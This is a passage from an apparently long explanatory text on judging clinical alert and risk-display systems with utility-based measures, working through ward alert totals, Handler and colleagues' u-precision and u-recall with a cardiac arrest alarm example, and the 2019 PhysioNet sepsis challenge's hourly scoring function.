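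The result also depends heavily on false reassurance, which is hard to measure. If it affected no patients, the display's total would be 3.6, more than twice the alert's. If it affected one in five false negatives, the display's total would be −0.4. If the display spared one in a hundred true negatives an unnecessary work-up, its total would rise by 0.83.

An automatic order for a work-up reaches every patient with a positive prediction and interrupts nobody. Its total utility is 30 − 12 = 18, far above the other two. But this assumes that the penalty for an unnecessary work-up is small, that the work-up is as effective as a clinician's response, and that a negative prediction leaves usual care unchanged. If the penalty for each unnecessary action were 0.25, the total would be zero, and the penalty for unnecessarily using an intensive care bed could easily be larger. Automation therefore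 suits actions that do little harm to patients who do not need them.

### What an alert gains by being early

These totals give a response the same value whenever it comes. Often, though, someone would have opened the display later anyway, and the alert's only advantage is speed. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (2013), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, a paper first presented in 1999, worked out the value of that advantage for email notifications. They compare telling the user about a message now with waiting until the user next checks. For an alert sent as soon as the message arrives, their formula amounts to

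net value of alert = expected wait × expected loss per hour − expected interruption cost

The expected loss per hour averages over how urgent the message might be, weighted by the probability of each level. The interruption cost is a similar average over what the user might be doing, such as browsing documents or listening to a presentation. Horvitz and colleagues planned to estimate the user's activity from their calendar, sounds in the room, and keyboard and mouse use. The interruption cost also depends on the alert's design. A window that covers the user's work and has to be dismissed has a higher interruption cost than one that disappears by itself.

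For the ward model, suppose that each hour of delay reduces utility by 0.1 for a deteriorating patient, and each interruption reduces it by 0.05. Only 20% of positive predictions are true, so the expected loss is 0.02 per hour of delay for each positive prediction. An alert is therefore worthwhile if the wait would otherwise be longer than 2.5 hours. During the day, when a charge nurse might open the display within an hour, the net value of an alert is 0.02 − 0.05 = −0.03. At night, if nobody would look for six hours, it is 0.12 − 0.05 = 0.07. A hospital could reasonably use a display by day and alerts by night. Unnecessary work-ups do not affect this comparison if staff would do them either way, only at different times.

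The calculation assumes that the alert arrives immediately, but a pop-up in the patient's record appears only when someone opens the record. A page can reach staff sooner. DIHI, the health innovation institute at Duke University, describes a deterioration model in use since May 2025. It calculates each patient's risk every 20 minutes and sends a page if the risk is above a set threshold.

Horvitz and colleagues extend the formula to several messages sent together by adding up the value of each message and subtracting the harm of a single, slightly longer interruption. If five patients would each otherwise wait an hour, each message is worth 0.02 and each separate interruption has a harm of 0.05, so five separate alerts have a total value of 5 × (0.02 − 0.05) = −0.15. One message with all five names, with an interruption harm of 0.08, has a value of 0.10 − 0.08 = 0.02. A clinician whom Khan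 and Schnipper interviewed asked for batched alerts for this reason, noting that many do not need an urgent response. The gain disappears if the system holds back the first name for hours while it waits for the fifth.

### A table for the evaluator

An evaluator can record these judgements in a table with one row for each outcome in each channel.

| Outcome | Channel | Who sees it | Likely action | Benefit | Cost |
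|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive | Alert | | | | |
| True positive | Display | | | | |
| True positive | Automatic action | | | | |
| False positive | Alert | | | | |
| False positive | Display | | | | |
| False positive | Automatic action | | | | |
| True negative | Alert | | | | |
| True negative | Display | | | | |
| True negative | Automatic action | | | | |
| False negative | Alert | | | | |
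| False negative | Display | | | | |
| False negative | Automatic action | | | | |

The column for who sees the output should name both a role and a device. The study protocol *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* describes wards where physicians move between units and read the record on mobile devices, while nurses mostly stay in one unit and use a mobile desktop computer. A score that appears only on the desktop screen would reach the nurses but miss most of the physicians.

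The likely action should be a change from usual care, such as "nurse repeats vital signs two hours earlier". If the evaluator cannot name a change, the benefit is zero. The last two columns are averages per output in that row, so they already include the response probability. For the ward model's alert, a true positive has a benefit of 0.5 and a cost of 0.05. A false positive has a cost of 0.10, with 0.05 from the interruption and 0.05 from the work-ups that follow half of the alerts. With 30 true positives and 120 false positives, the total is 30 × (0.5 − 0.05) − 120 × 0.10 = 1.5, as before. On the display, a true positive has a benefit of 0.2, a false positive a cost of 0.02 and a false negative a cost of 0.1.

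An average can hide large differences between patients. If staff are already treating a third of the true positives, the evaluator should split the true-positive row in two, because an alert doesn't help those patients but still interrupts staff. Splitting the row also makes the assumption easier to check against the hospital's records.

Published studies may not provide enough information to fill in the table. Amusa and colleagues found that reports of models in use often leave out the threshold, how frequently the score is updated and what the screen looks like, so an evaluator will usually have to watch how staff on the ward use the system.

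### Letting only the highest scores interrupt

A hospital can use both channels by sending alerts for the highest scores and showing lower scores only on a display. CHARTwatch uses this tiered design, with phone alerts for high-risk patients and risk groups shown in the handover tool.

Suppose 50 of the ward model's 150 positive predictions have high scores, and 18 of those are true positives. The other 100 have middling scores, and 12 of those are true positives. The response probabilities and costs are unchanged.

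| Tier | Patients | Deteriorate | Total utility as an alert | Total utility on a display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 50 | 18 | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| Middle score | 100 | 12 | −3.4 | 0.6 |
| Low score | 850 | 20 | 0 (no alert) | −2.0 |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

The original alert's total of 1.5 combined a gain of 4.9 from the high scores with a loss of 3.4 from the middle ones. Sending alerts for the high scores and displaying the rest gives 4.9 + 0.6 − 2.0 = 3.5, more than twice the total of either single channel. Hiding the low scores raises the total to 5.5, unless staff find a blank space as reassuring as a low number, in which case it stays at 3.5.

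Each tier needs its own rows because two categories of prediction can't describe three different messages. A patient who deteriorates with a middle score is a true positive by the original cutoff. But staff who know that serious cases trigger an alert may take an amber label to mean the patient can wait. The prediction then has some of the effects of a false negative. With three tiers and two possible patient outcomes, the evaluator needs six rows, compared with four for a single channel.

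A system can also use both channels for the same patient. In the trial by Walsh and colleagues, the pop-up appeared with the icon, and the icon remained after the clinician dismissed the pop-up. A clinician could dismiss the pop-up and still act later. An evaluator who records every dismissed alert as having no benefit would miss those cases.

The clinicians Khan and Schnipper interviewed wanted the most critical alerts to be the most interruptive, as in a tiered system, and some suggested flags for the rest. The 15 clinicians were volunteers from one hospital, and an email to about 444 people brought only four positive replies, so stronger opinions may be overrepresented. People who approve alerts at the same institution described pressure toward more interruption. One said that colleagues preferred too many alerts to too few, and another said that they did not trust clinicians to act without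 being interrupted.

A high score does not always warrant a critical message, because staff are often already treating the sickest patients. A design that interrupts only for the highest scores may therefore concentrate its alerts where they add least. If staff have already begun to treat 10 of the 18 deteriorating patients in the top tier, the total for that tier falls from 4.9 to 4 − 2.5 − 1.6 = −0.1. If the system detects from the record that treatment has begun and withholds those 10 alerts, the interruption penalty falls from 2.5 to 2.0 and the total rises to 0.4.

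## Scoring each prediction against the opposite prediction

A total such as the ward's 3.5 shows whether a design does more good than harm, but not how much benefit it missed, because that depends on what would have happened if the model had made the opposite prediction. Handler and colleagues call the value of that alternative complementary utility and use it to define new versions of precision, recall and other count-based metrics, which they call u-metrics.

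### Three assumptions behind count-based metrics

According to Handler and colleagues, counts of true and false predictions measure a model's worth correctly only if three assumptions hold:

- Only true predictions do good, and only false ones do harm.
- Every prediction has the same weight.
- The gain or loss from a prediction is as large as the loss or gain that the opposite prediction would have produced.

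The first assumption fails when another alarm sounds for a cardiac arrest that a team is already treating, because the alarm is correct but gets in the way. The second assumption fails for an alert that prompts a nurse to give a short-acting anti-seizure drug, because the alert is worth little if it comes hours too early or too late for the nurse to fetch the drug. The third assumption fails in the hospital where physicians choose the bed and the model only sends notices. A false negative there has a utility of zero, but the opposite prediction could have led physicians to move the patient to intensive care and was worth much more.

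The assumptions can also hold. Handler and colleagues imagine a hospital with few isolation rooms that uses a model's predictions of active tuberculosis to decide who gets one. The people responsible assign a value of 1 to every correct prediction and −1 to every wrong one. The u-metrics then give the same results as the count-based metrics.

### Building the matrix

The usual table of outcomes has a row for positive predictions, a row for negative ones, and columns for true and false. Handler and colleagues keep the rows but sort the predictions by whether they did good or harm, and add up utilities where the usual table has counts. This gives four cells for what happened, known as realised utility:

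- BP (beneficial positives): the benefit from positive predictions
- AP (adverse positives): the harm from positive predictions
- BN (beneficial negatives): the benefit from negative predictions
- AN (adverse negatives): the harm from negative predictions

Four more cells hold the complementary utility, which is based on what the opposite prediction would have done. The evaluator records the harm avoided if the actual prediction did good, or the benefit missed if it did harm.

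| | Harm avoided | Benefit realised | Harm realised | Benefit missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive prediction | Ac(BP) | BP | AP | Bc(AP) |
| Negative prediction | Ac(BN) | BN | AN | Bc(AN) |

The letters A and B stand for adverse and beneficial, and the small c for complementary. Bc(AN), for example, is the benefit that adverse negatives would have brought if they had been positive. All entries are positive amounts. A prediction with a realised utility of zero counts as adverse if the opposite prediction would have helped, and as beneficial if the opposite prediction would have harmed.

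The two main ratios are

u-precision = BP / (BP + AP)

u-recall = BP / (BP + Bc(AN))

U-precision is the benefit from positive predictions as a share of all their effects, good and bad. U-recall is the benefit they captured as a share of what they could have captured. Ordinary recall is another name for sensitivity, but Handler and colleagues give u-sensitivity a separate formula:

u-sensitivity = BP / (BP + AN)

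Its denominator contains the harm that negative predictions did, whereas u-recall's contains the benefit they missed. Under the third assumption, these two amounts are equal, so one formula works for both. They can differ in an alarm system, where missing an event may do no harm beyond usual care but still miss a large benefit.

### The cardiac arrest alarm

In the example that Handler and colleagues call Scenario B, a model predicts every ten seconds whether a patient will have a cardiac arrest within five minutes. Each positive prediction sounds a loud alarm. A hospital committee sets the values after a pilot study:

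- The first true alarm for an event has a benefit of 1.
- Each further true alarm for that event does 0.2 of harm, because it distracts the staff.
- A false alarm does 1 of harm, because it can call out the response team for nothing.
- A negative prediction has a utility of zero, because nobody sees it and staff stay as watchful as usual.

These values also determine the complementary values, which are the values of the opposite predictions. If the model never predicted an event, its first false negative for that event missed a benefit of 1. All other false negatives avoided a redundant alarm, which would have caused 0.2 of harm. A true negative avoided a false alarm, which would have caused 1 of harm. The alternative to a positive prediction is no alarm, which has a value of zero.

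The data contain eight predictions and two events.

| No. | Event | Prediction | Usual label | Realised utility | Complementary utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Negative | False negative | 0 BN | 0.2 Ac(BN) |
| 2 | 1 | Positive | True positive | 1.0 BP | 0 Ac(BP) |
| 3 | 1 | Positive | True positive | 0.2 AP | 0 Bc(AP) |
| 4 | 1 | Negative | False negative | 0 BN | 0.2 Ac(BN) |
| 5 | None | Positive | False positive | 1.0 AP | 0 Bc(AP) |
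| 6 | None | Negative | True negative | 0 BN | 1.0 Ac(BN) |
| 7 | 2 | Negative | False negative | 0 AN | 1.0 Bc(AN) |
| 8 | 2 | Negative | False negative | 0 BN | 0.2 Ac(BN) |

Adding up the cells gives BP = 1.0, AP = 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2, Ac(BN) = 1.6 and Bc(AN) = 1.0. The other four totals are zero.

| | Count-based | Utility-based |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 2 / (2 + 1) = 0.67 | 1.0 / (1.0 + 1.2) = 0.45 |
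| Recall | 2 / (2 + 4) = 0.33 | 1.0 / (1.0 + 1.0) = 0.50 |

Precision falls because prediction 3, though true, was a nuisance. Recall rises because the model caught one of the two events and the extra false negatives no longer count.

U-sensitivity is 1.0 / (1.0 + 0) = 1.00, because missing the arrest caused no more harm than usual care would have. Handler and colleagues describe sensitivity as the fraction of events correctly predicted, but their formula gives a perfect score to a model that missed half of them. If missing the second arrest had also caused 1 unit of new harm, for instance because software had cancelled the patient's monitoring, u-sensitivity would be 0.50, the same as u-recall.

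Just weighting the usual four counts would not solve the problem. The two true positives would sum to 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8 and the false negatives to zero, so the usual formula for recall would give 0.8 / 0.8 = 1.00. Handler and colleagues object that the formula no longer measures recall when a cell mixes benefit and harm. They also object to relabelling true positives as false negatives when staff have no time to act on them.

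In a second comparison, two models have the same ordinary recall but catch different numbers of events. Each makes ten predictions per event. The first is right five times for every event, so it catches all of them. The second is right all ten times for half of the events and misses the rest completely. Ordinary recall is 50% for both, while u-recall is 100% for the first and 50% for the second.

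### The same eight predictions on a display

Now suppose that the hospital switches off the alarm and shows the model's output as a high or low score on a screen. The eight predictions and their usual labels stay the same, but the evaluator needs new rules. These are illustrative:

- The first high score for an event has a benefit of 0.4. On the ward in the earlier example, staff responded to a fifth of display messages and half of alerts, and 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. This is generous for an arrest less than five minutes away.
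- Each further high score for that event has a benefit of 0.1, because it gives staff another chance to notice.
- A false high score does 0.1 of harm. Someone may check the patient needlessly, but can do so before calling the team.
- A low score before an arrest does 0.1 of harm through false reassurance.
- A correct low score has a value of zero, because staff are unlikely to cancel any care on the strength of a score that changes every ten seconds.

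Recent work on alarms gives some support for the change of sign for repeated true positives. *Forecasting cumulative intraoperative hypotension burden* (2026), a study of low blood pressure during surgery, counts only new warnings but notes that a persistent alert may remain clinically relevant.

| No. | Realised utility | Complementary utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 AN | 0.1 Bc(AN) |
| 2 | 0.4 BP | 0.1 Ac(BP) |
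| 3 | 0.1 BP | 0.1 Ac(BP) |
| 4 | 0.1 AN | 0.1 Bc(AN) |
| 5 | 0.1 AP | 0 Bc(AP) |
| 6 | 0 BN | 0.1 Ac(BN) |
| 7 | 0.1 AN | 0.4 Bc(AN) |
| 8 | 0.1 AN | 0.1 Bc(AN) |

Six of the eight cells change:

| Cell | Alarm | Display |
|---|---|---|
| BP | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| AP | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| BN | 0 | 0 |
| AN | 0 | 0.4 |
| Ac(BP) | 0 | 0.2 |
| Bc(AP) | 0 | 0 |
| Ac(BN) | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| Bc(AN) | 1.0 | 0.7 |

U-precision rises from 0.45 to 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83, and u-recall falls from 0.50 to 0.5 / 1.2 = 0.42. Prediction 3 is now beneficial instead of harmful. Predictions 1, 4 and 8 do harm instead of avoiding a nuisance, because staff can now see them.

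The display rules also leave out the work a display can create for nurses. *From perception to response*, a review of wearable monitors for hospital patients, found that replacing alarms with a review of trends reduced the immediate burden of alerts but added scheduled checks and paperwork for nurses. If the display needs such checks, the evaluator should subtract the time they take.

### How much depends on the scoring rules

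In Scenario B, the 0.2 penalty matters less than the decision to stop giving a repeated alarm full credit.

| Treatment of the second true alarm | Precision |
|---|---|
| Full credit | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Ignored | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| 0.2 of harm | 1/2.2 = 0.45 |
| Counted as a false alarm | 1/3 = 0.33 |

Other researchers have reached some of these results without utilities, by changing what they count. *Dynamic Survival Analysis for Early Event Prediction* (2024) uses event recall, the share of events that the model predicted. Event recall for Scenario B is 1/2, the same as u-recall. The study also uses alarm precision, the share of alarms that come within a set time before an event. This measure still gives full credit to repeated alarms. *Horizon-Aware Early Event Prediction for Tokamak Disruption Alarms* (2026), on alarms for experimental fusion reactors, credits one true alarm per event and counts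 each duplicate as false, as in the last row of the table. The u-metrics are more useful when a repeated alarm is worth something between a success and an error, or when its value depends on the channel.

Handler and colleagues tested their formulas on a public set of blood pressure readings, using the alarm rules from Scenario B and a model that predicted high blood pressure within the next 24 hours. When repeated alerts were not suppressed, ordinary precision was 0.29 and u-precision was 0.20. They compared both with the share of alarms that signaled a new event, which was 18%. U-precision was closer, but the benchmark is itself a simple count. The test was also small. The 23 unwanted alarms made up 82% of the total, which implies about 28 alarms.

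The penalty for a false alarm has a larger effect. The committee in Scenario B decided that a false alarm does as much harm as a useful warning of a cardiac arrest does good. The three alarms then have a total utility of 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2, so the hospital would do better without them. If the harm of a false alarm were only 0.1, the total would be 0.7 and u-precision would be 1.0 / 1.3 = 0.77, higher than the count-based figure. The alarms break even when a false alarm's harm is 0.8, so a hospital that is unsure whether that harm is 0.5 or 1 cannot tell from these eight predictions whether to keep the alarm.

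### What the opposite prediction would have done

Handler and colleagues define complementary utility for one prediction at a time, but the value of an alarm depends on the alarms around it. If prediction 1 had been positive, it would have been the first alarm for event 1, with a benefit of 1, and prediction 2 would have been redundant. The same problem arises with predictions 7 and 8, since either could have been the first alarm for event 2.

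Applying the definition literally would give predictions 1, 7 and 8 a missed benefit of 1 each. U-recall would then be 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.25, although the model missed only one event. The rules in Scenario B prevent this by allowing one unit of benefit per event. Someone writing new rules should therefore first set the maximum total benefit for each event, then divide it among the predictions. The display rules do this by giving the first high score 0.4 and each later one 0.1.

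Even a consistent set of rules relies on a guess about events that did not happen. Schuler and colleagues point out that a live alert can change everything recorded after it. If a team had responded to prediction 2, the patient's vital signs might have improved, and the model might never have made prediction 3. Four predictions, each with or without an alert, produce 2⁴ = 16 possible histories. Data from a model running silently show only the history in which no alert fired.

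Schuler and colleagues recommend counting only the first alert for each patient when no data from live use exist. No earlier alert could have affected the patient's record up to that point, so the count is a fair estimate of how many first alerts staff would receive. This is more reliable than assigning a value to every later prediction, but it does not measure the harm from repeated alerts.

### Ratios that are undefined or cannot change

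Some ratios become uninformative if the scoring rules keep a cell at zero. Handler and colleagues define twelve utility-based ratios. In Scenario B, negative predictions never have any realised utility, so BN and AN are always zero. Three of the ratios are therefore 0/0 and undefined, including the negative version of u-precision, BN / (BN + AN). Six others, including u-sensitivity, equal 0 or 1 whenever they are defined, however good the model is. Only three can differ between a better model and a worse one: u-precision, u-recall and the share of potential harm from positive predictions that the model actually caused, which here is 1.2 / (1.2 + 1.6) = 0.43.

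Handler and colleagues acknowledge the problem and advise care in choosing a metric. An evaluator also needs a rule for undefined results, especially if software will choose the cutoff. The fusion study reports an undefined precision as undefined but treats it as zero when choosing a model, so that a model that never raises an alarm isn't chosen just because its precision is undefined.

On the display, false reassurance gives AN a value of 0.4, so the negative version of u-precision is 0 / 0.4 = 0. This zero is a real result because the low scores caused some harm and no benefit.

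### Ratios can favour the worse model

Handler and colleagues claim that u-metrics will always outperform count-based metrics unless equal weights fit the workflow better than the values the hospital chose. This is nearly true by definition, since values that fit better should give a more accurate score. It does not establish how often a committee's estimates fit better than equal weights.

There is some evidence that rough utility estimates are good enough. In *Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?*, Dyrland, Lundervold and Porta Mana (2022) compared classifiers, which are models that sort cases into groups. They found that even with errors in the utilities as large as 20% of the highest utility, a utility-weighted total ranked more pairs of classifiers correctly than precision or several other popular metrics did.

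But this result supports metrics that are totals, whereas u-precision and u-recall are ratios. Dyrland and colleagues argue from decision theory that a valid metric must be the sum of each outcome's frequency times its utility. They show that precision cannot be written in this form, so for any set of utilities it will rank some pairs of classifiers wrongly.

Their main example is a factory that uses a classifier to find long-lasting components. A true positive earns 15 and a false positive loses 335. A false negative loses 35 and a true negative earns 165. Applying Handler and colleagues' formulas to these figures gives the last two rows of the table.

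| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain per component | 3.5 | −3.5 |
| Precision | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Recall | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| U-precision | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| U-recall | 0.54 | 0.86 |

B does better on all four ratios but loses money. The utilities are exactly right, but u-precision and u-recall leave out the value of true negatives, the source of most of the factory's gains.

An alarm system avoids this particular error if negative predictions really have no effect. The total is then

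total utility = available benefit × u-recall × (2 − 1 / u-precision)

where the available benefit is BP + Bc(AN). For Scenario B, this gives 2 × 0.50 × (2 − 2.2) = −0.2, as before. The formula also shows that a u-precision below 0.5 means the alarms do more harm than good, which is easy to miss for anyone used to ordinary precision, where 0.45 would be a very good result for a hospital alarm.

The formula does not work for the display, where low scores do harm. The display's total is 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.4 = 0, better than the alarm's −0.2. If each low score before an arrest did 0.2 of harm, the display's total would fall to −0.4, below the alarm's, but u-precision and u-recall would stay at 0.83 and 0.42. An evaluator should therefore report the total alongside the ratios and use the total to choose between designs.

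### Comparing different workflows

The display's u-precision of 0.83 is nearly twice the alarm's, but this does not show that the display is nearly twice as good, because the two figures come from different rules and the display's benefit is only half as large. Handler and colleagues accept that models are hard to compare across contexts, and suggest that researchers share models and data or publish results for a range of utility values. *From perception to response* lists what else such a comparison needs, including the alert settings, the number of alerts per patient per day, and how often staff acknowledged an alert, went to the bedside and intervened.

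U-precision also depends on where the zero point is set. Dyrland and colleagues turn the factory example into a medical one by adding 335 to each value and treating the results as months of life for patients with one of two kinds of tumour. Classifier A is still better, by seven months on average, but u-precision is now 1.00 for both classifiers because no outcome has a value below zero. Measuring from usual care fixes the zero point within one hospital, but it can still differ between hospitals. An alarm that is slightly helpful where nurses check patients every eight hours may be slightly harmful where they check every hour, which would move its utility from BP to AP.

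### Later use

Few later studies have used the method, and there is little published criticism of it. *Common medical statistics often wrong or misleading* (2022), an announcement from OSF HealthCare, the health system where Handler works, called it "simple, yet revolutionary" and recommended it for anything from weather alerts to stock market predictions. *Can a 5-to-90-day Mortality Predictor Perform Consistently* (Handler, Lee and colleagues, 2023) evaluated a model meant to prompt conversations about end-of-life care. It reported ordinary precision and recall, which were 25% and 58% at the lower of two cutoffs. The model made one prediction per hospital stay, so repeated alarms were not a concern. But both figures count a correct flag in full even when the patient had already had the conversation.

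Count-based metrics remain common even in work on repeated alerts. *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring* (2026) used the F1 score, which combines ordinary precision and recall, to choose how long to hold back further alerts from its threshold rules. Researchers who include consequences have often used other methods. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluations should model the real effects of decisions, and describes accuracy, the most common metric, as an unrealistic special case of net benefit. *Partial VOROS* combines the costs of errors with a minimum precision and a limit on the number of alerts, and was tested on hospital alerts.

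*The Clinical Utility of Traditional and Machine Learning Alarms during the Care* (2026) uses the closest measure to u-precision in recent clinical work, though it does not cite Handler and colleagues. The study covered 526 acutely ill patients who received hospital care at home. Researchers reviewed the records and labelled an alarm useful if the patient's care had changed after it. Of the simple threshold alarms, 7.3% were useful, compared with 24.7% of alarms from a standard early warning score and 18.1% from a machine learning model. These percentages equal u-precision if every useful alarm has a benefit of 1 and every other alarm has a harm of 1. Because the labels are based on what clinicians did, no committee has to guess which alarms helped, but a clinician may have been going to change the patient's care anyway.

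## Timing, repeated predictions and suppressed alerts

Whether an alarm changes a patient's care depends on when it sounds and how many alarms came before it. Most ward models run every hour or more often, so the evaluator must value a long series of predictions about the same event.

### Overlapping prediction windows

Suppose a model predicts every hour, on the hour, whether a patient will deteriorate in the next 12 hours. If a patient deteriorates at 15:30, the event falls within the windows of all 12 predictions from 04:00 to 15:00. One deterioration therefore produces 12 true positives or false negatives. It would produce 36 if the model made a prediction every 20 minutes, as the Epic sepsis model does.

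Handler and colleagues give several reasons to accept the overlap. A model that ran once a day at midnight could give at most one minute's warning of an event at 00:01. Longer windows contain more events, which makes positive predictions more likely to come true. Frequent predictions also help a model learn from brief signals, such as a short spell of irregular heartbeat after bypass surgery.

Many cardiac monitors sound an alarm for every pair of early extra beats, because such pairs can precede a dangerous rhythm within a few hours. Many of these alarms may point to the same event, which is easy to miss because each one seems new. A prediction's time window can also contain two events. Handler and colleagues then end the window at the first event, so that each prediction belongs to only one.

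Results depend on whether the evaluator counts predictions, alerts or patients. In a hypothetical example, a model scores four patients every hour for a day. One patient deteriorates at the end of the day, and the model's predictions for that patient are positive in six of the last 12 hours, in two separate three-hour runs. The other three patients stay well but have one positive prediction each. The system sends an alert whenever a patient's prediction changes from negative to positive.

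| Unit | True positives | False positives | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 6 | 3 | 67% | 50% |
| Alert | 2 | 3 | 40% | Not defined |
| Patient | 1 | 3 | 25% | 100% |

If one of the healthy patients had positive predictions for ten consecutive hours, precision per prediction would drop to 33%, while the other two rows would stay the same. Staff who receive alerts would notice no difference, but staff who look at a display would see a wrong score for those ten hours.

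Researchers often reduce each patient's series of predictions to one score. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* describes two ways to do this. Fixed-horizon evaluation takes the score a set number of hours before onset. Peak-score evaluation takes the highest score up to onset, which mimics a system that sends an alarm the first time a score crosses the cutoff. The peak doesn't show how early the alarm came, and patients who stay longer have more chances to reach a high score. *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis* keeps more information about timing by taking the highest score in each 12-hour block. It also fixes the number of alerts per hour and reports how many sepsis cases the model finds early each day.

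### The utility function of the 2019 sepsis challenge

Another approach is to score the prediction for every hour but give the hours different values. PhysioNet, an online archive of medical data, did this in a 2019 contest to predict sepsis in intensive care. Teams had to make a positive or negative prediction for every hour of each patient's stay. *Early Prediction of Sepsis from Clinical Data* (Reyna, Josef and colleagues, 2019), the paper on the contest, cites research linking each hour of delayed treatment to a 4–8% increase in mortality.

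The score depends on h, the number of hours since sepsis began, which is negative before onset.

| Patient | Time | Positive prediction | Negative prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | More than 12 hours before onset | −0.05 | 0 |
| Sepsis | 12 to 6 hours before | (h + 12) / 6, rising from 0 to 1 | 0 |
| Sepsis | 6 hours before to 3 hours after | (3 − h) / 9, falling from 1 to 0 | −2 × (h + 6) / 9, falling from 0 to −2 |
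| No sepsis | Any | −0.05 | 0 |

*Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data* (Reyna, Josef and colleagues, 2020) explains the values it assigns to predictions. Late and missed predictions can lead to deaths, while very early ones may be implausible or unhelpful. False predictions cause alarm fatigue, unnecessary antibiotic use and distrust of the model.

The organisers add up the scores for all hours and patients, then rescale the total:

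scaled score = (total − total for a silent model) / (best possible total − total for a silent model)

A model that never predicts sepsis scores 0, and a perfect model scores 1. A model that does more harm than good scores below 0.

### One patient, hour by hour

The table follows an invented patient from 14 hours before onset to 3 hours after. The difference column shows how much better a positive prediction scores than a negative one.

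| Hours from onset | If positive | If negative | Difference | Model's prediction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −14 | −0.05 | 0 | −0.05 | Negative | 0 |
| −13 | −0.05 | 0 | −0.05 | Positive | −0.05 |
| −12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Negative | 0 |
| −11 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 | Negative | 0 |
| −10 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | Negative | 0 |
| −9 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | Negative | 0 |
| −8 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | Positive | 0.67 |
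| −7 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.83 | Positive | 0.83 |
| −6 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | Negative | 0 |
| −5 | 0.89 | −0.22 | 1.11 | Negative | −0.22 |
| −4 | 0.78 | −0.44 | 1.22 | Positive | 0.78 |
| −3 | 0.67 | −0.67 | 1.33 | Positive | 0.67 |
| −2 | 0.56 | −0.89 | 1.44 | Positive | 0.56 |
| −1 | 0.44 | −1.11 | 1.56 | Positive | 0.44 |
| 0 | 0.33 | −1.33 | 1.67 | Positive | 0.33 |
| +1 | 0.22 | −1.56 | 1.78 | Positive | 0.22 |
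| +2 | 0.11 | −1.78 | 1.89 | Positive | 0.11 |
| +3 | 0 | −2.00 | 2.00 | Positive | 0 |

The model's total is 4.34. A model that never alerts would score −10, and the best possible total is 7.5. For this patient alone, the scaled score is (4.34 + 10) / (7.5 + 10) = 0.82.

The reward for a positive prediction peaks six hours before onset, but the difference column keeps rising until three hours after it. The scaled score depends on this difference because rescaling compares each model with one that never predicts positive. A positive prediction three hours after onset therefore adds twice as much to the scaled score as one made at the supposedly ideal time, six hours before.

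Each correct positive hour also receives its own credit, whatever the model predicted before. This greatly affects how different prediction patterns rank.

| Pattern of predictions | Total | Scaled score |
|---|---|---|
| One positive, six hours before onset | −9.00 | 0.06 |
| Positive from onset onwards | −2.67 | 0.42 |
| The model in the example | 4.34 | 0.82 |
| Positive from 11 hours before onset onwards | 7.50 | 1.00 |

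For an interruptive alert, the pattern in the top row could be ideal, since one message at the best moment might be all the clinician needs. However, the function scores this pattern far below that of a model that makes no positive predictions until sepsis has begun. The function's scores suit a display that stays red, where each further hour gives someone else a chance to see the warning. If the hospital sent every positive prediction as an alert, the example model would interrupt staff 11 times about one patient.

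Reyna and colleagues invite hospitals to change the values and times to match local priorities. The function scores each hour separately, so adapting it to alerts would also require making the score depend on whether an alert had already fired.

### Why maximising utility means minimising a weighted error

Hammoud, Ramakrishnan and Henry (2019), in *Early Prediction of Sepsis Using Gradient Boosting Decision Trees with Optimal*, call the value in the difference column γ and prove that maximising any utility function of this kind is the same as minimising a weighted count of errors.

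The proof starts by redefining the right answer for each hour. It is positive if γ is above zero and negative if γ is below zero. A wrong answer then loses exactly the size of γ, written |γ|, compared with the right one, so

total utility = best possible total − sum of |γ| over the wrong answers

The best possible total depends only on the data, so a developer can maximise utility by minimising the weighted errors. In the example, the model is wrong at hours −13, −11, −10, −9, −6 and −5. The weights of these errors add up to 3.16, which subtracted from the best possible total of 7.50 gives a utility of 4.34, as before. The positive at hour −13 counts as an error even though the patient later develops sepsis.

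Developers can therefore use standard training methods and give each hour its own weight. The winning team also trained its model on the difference between the two utilities, according to *Signature Methods in Machine Learning* (2022).

However, the weights can have unwanted effects. The onset hour has about 33 times the weight of an hour more than 12 hours before onset. Hammoud and colleagues suggest that their model gave much higher scores in many early hours in exchange for a slightly higher score at onset. At the cutoff with the highest utility, 45% of patients without sepsis had at least one false alarm. Among the sepsis patients the model detected, the median first alarm came 27 hours before onset, when the utility function penalises alarms. A higher cutoff did not help much, because 283 of 407 patients had a higher score 15 hours before onset than at onset.

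The small penalty for false positives encourages this. A correct positive at onset is worth 1.67 and a false one loses 0.05. A positive prediction therefore raises expected utility if its chance of being correct is above 0.05 / (1.67 + 0.05), or about 3%, a risk at which few clinicians would want an alert.

A patient-level cutoff can give very different results. *Signature Methods in Machine Learning* reports one for the winning team's model. At that cutoff, the model flagged 1,777 of 2,927 patients with sepsis and 3,554 of 37,409 without it. Sensitivity was 61%, precision was 33%, and 9.5% of patients without sepsis had a false alarm. Differences between the two models may explain some of the gap between 9.5% and 45%.

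### Scores at the third hospital

Teams could train on data from two hospital systems, A and B, but not from a third, C. *Voting of predictive models for clinical outcomes* (Reyna and Clifford, 2020) reports that the winning entry scored 0.433 on new patients from A, 0.434 at B and −0.123 at C. The other four teams in the top five also scored below zero at C, between −0.042 and −0.156. A model that never raised an alert would have scored zero there, higher than all five. One low-ranked entry scored 0.182 at C, better than it did at A or B.

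Under the scoring rules, a model that misses every case of sepsis scores zero, so a score below zero must come from too many false or very early positive predictions.

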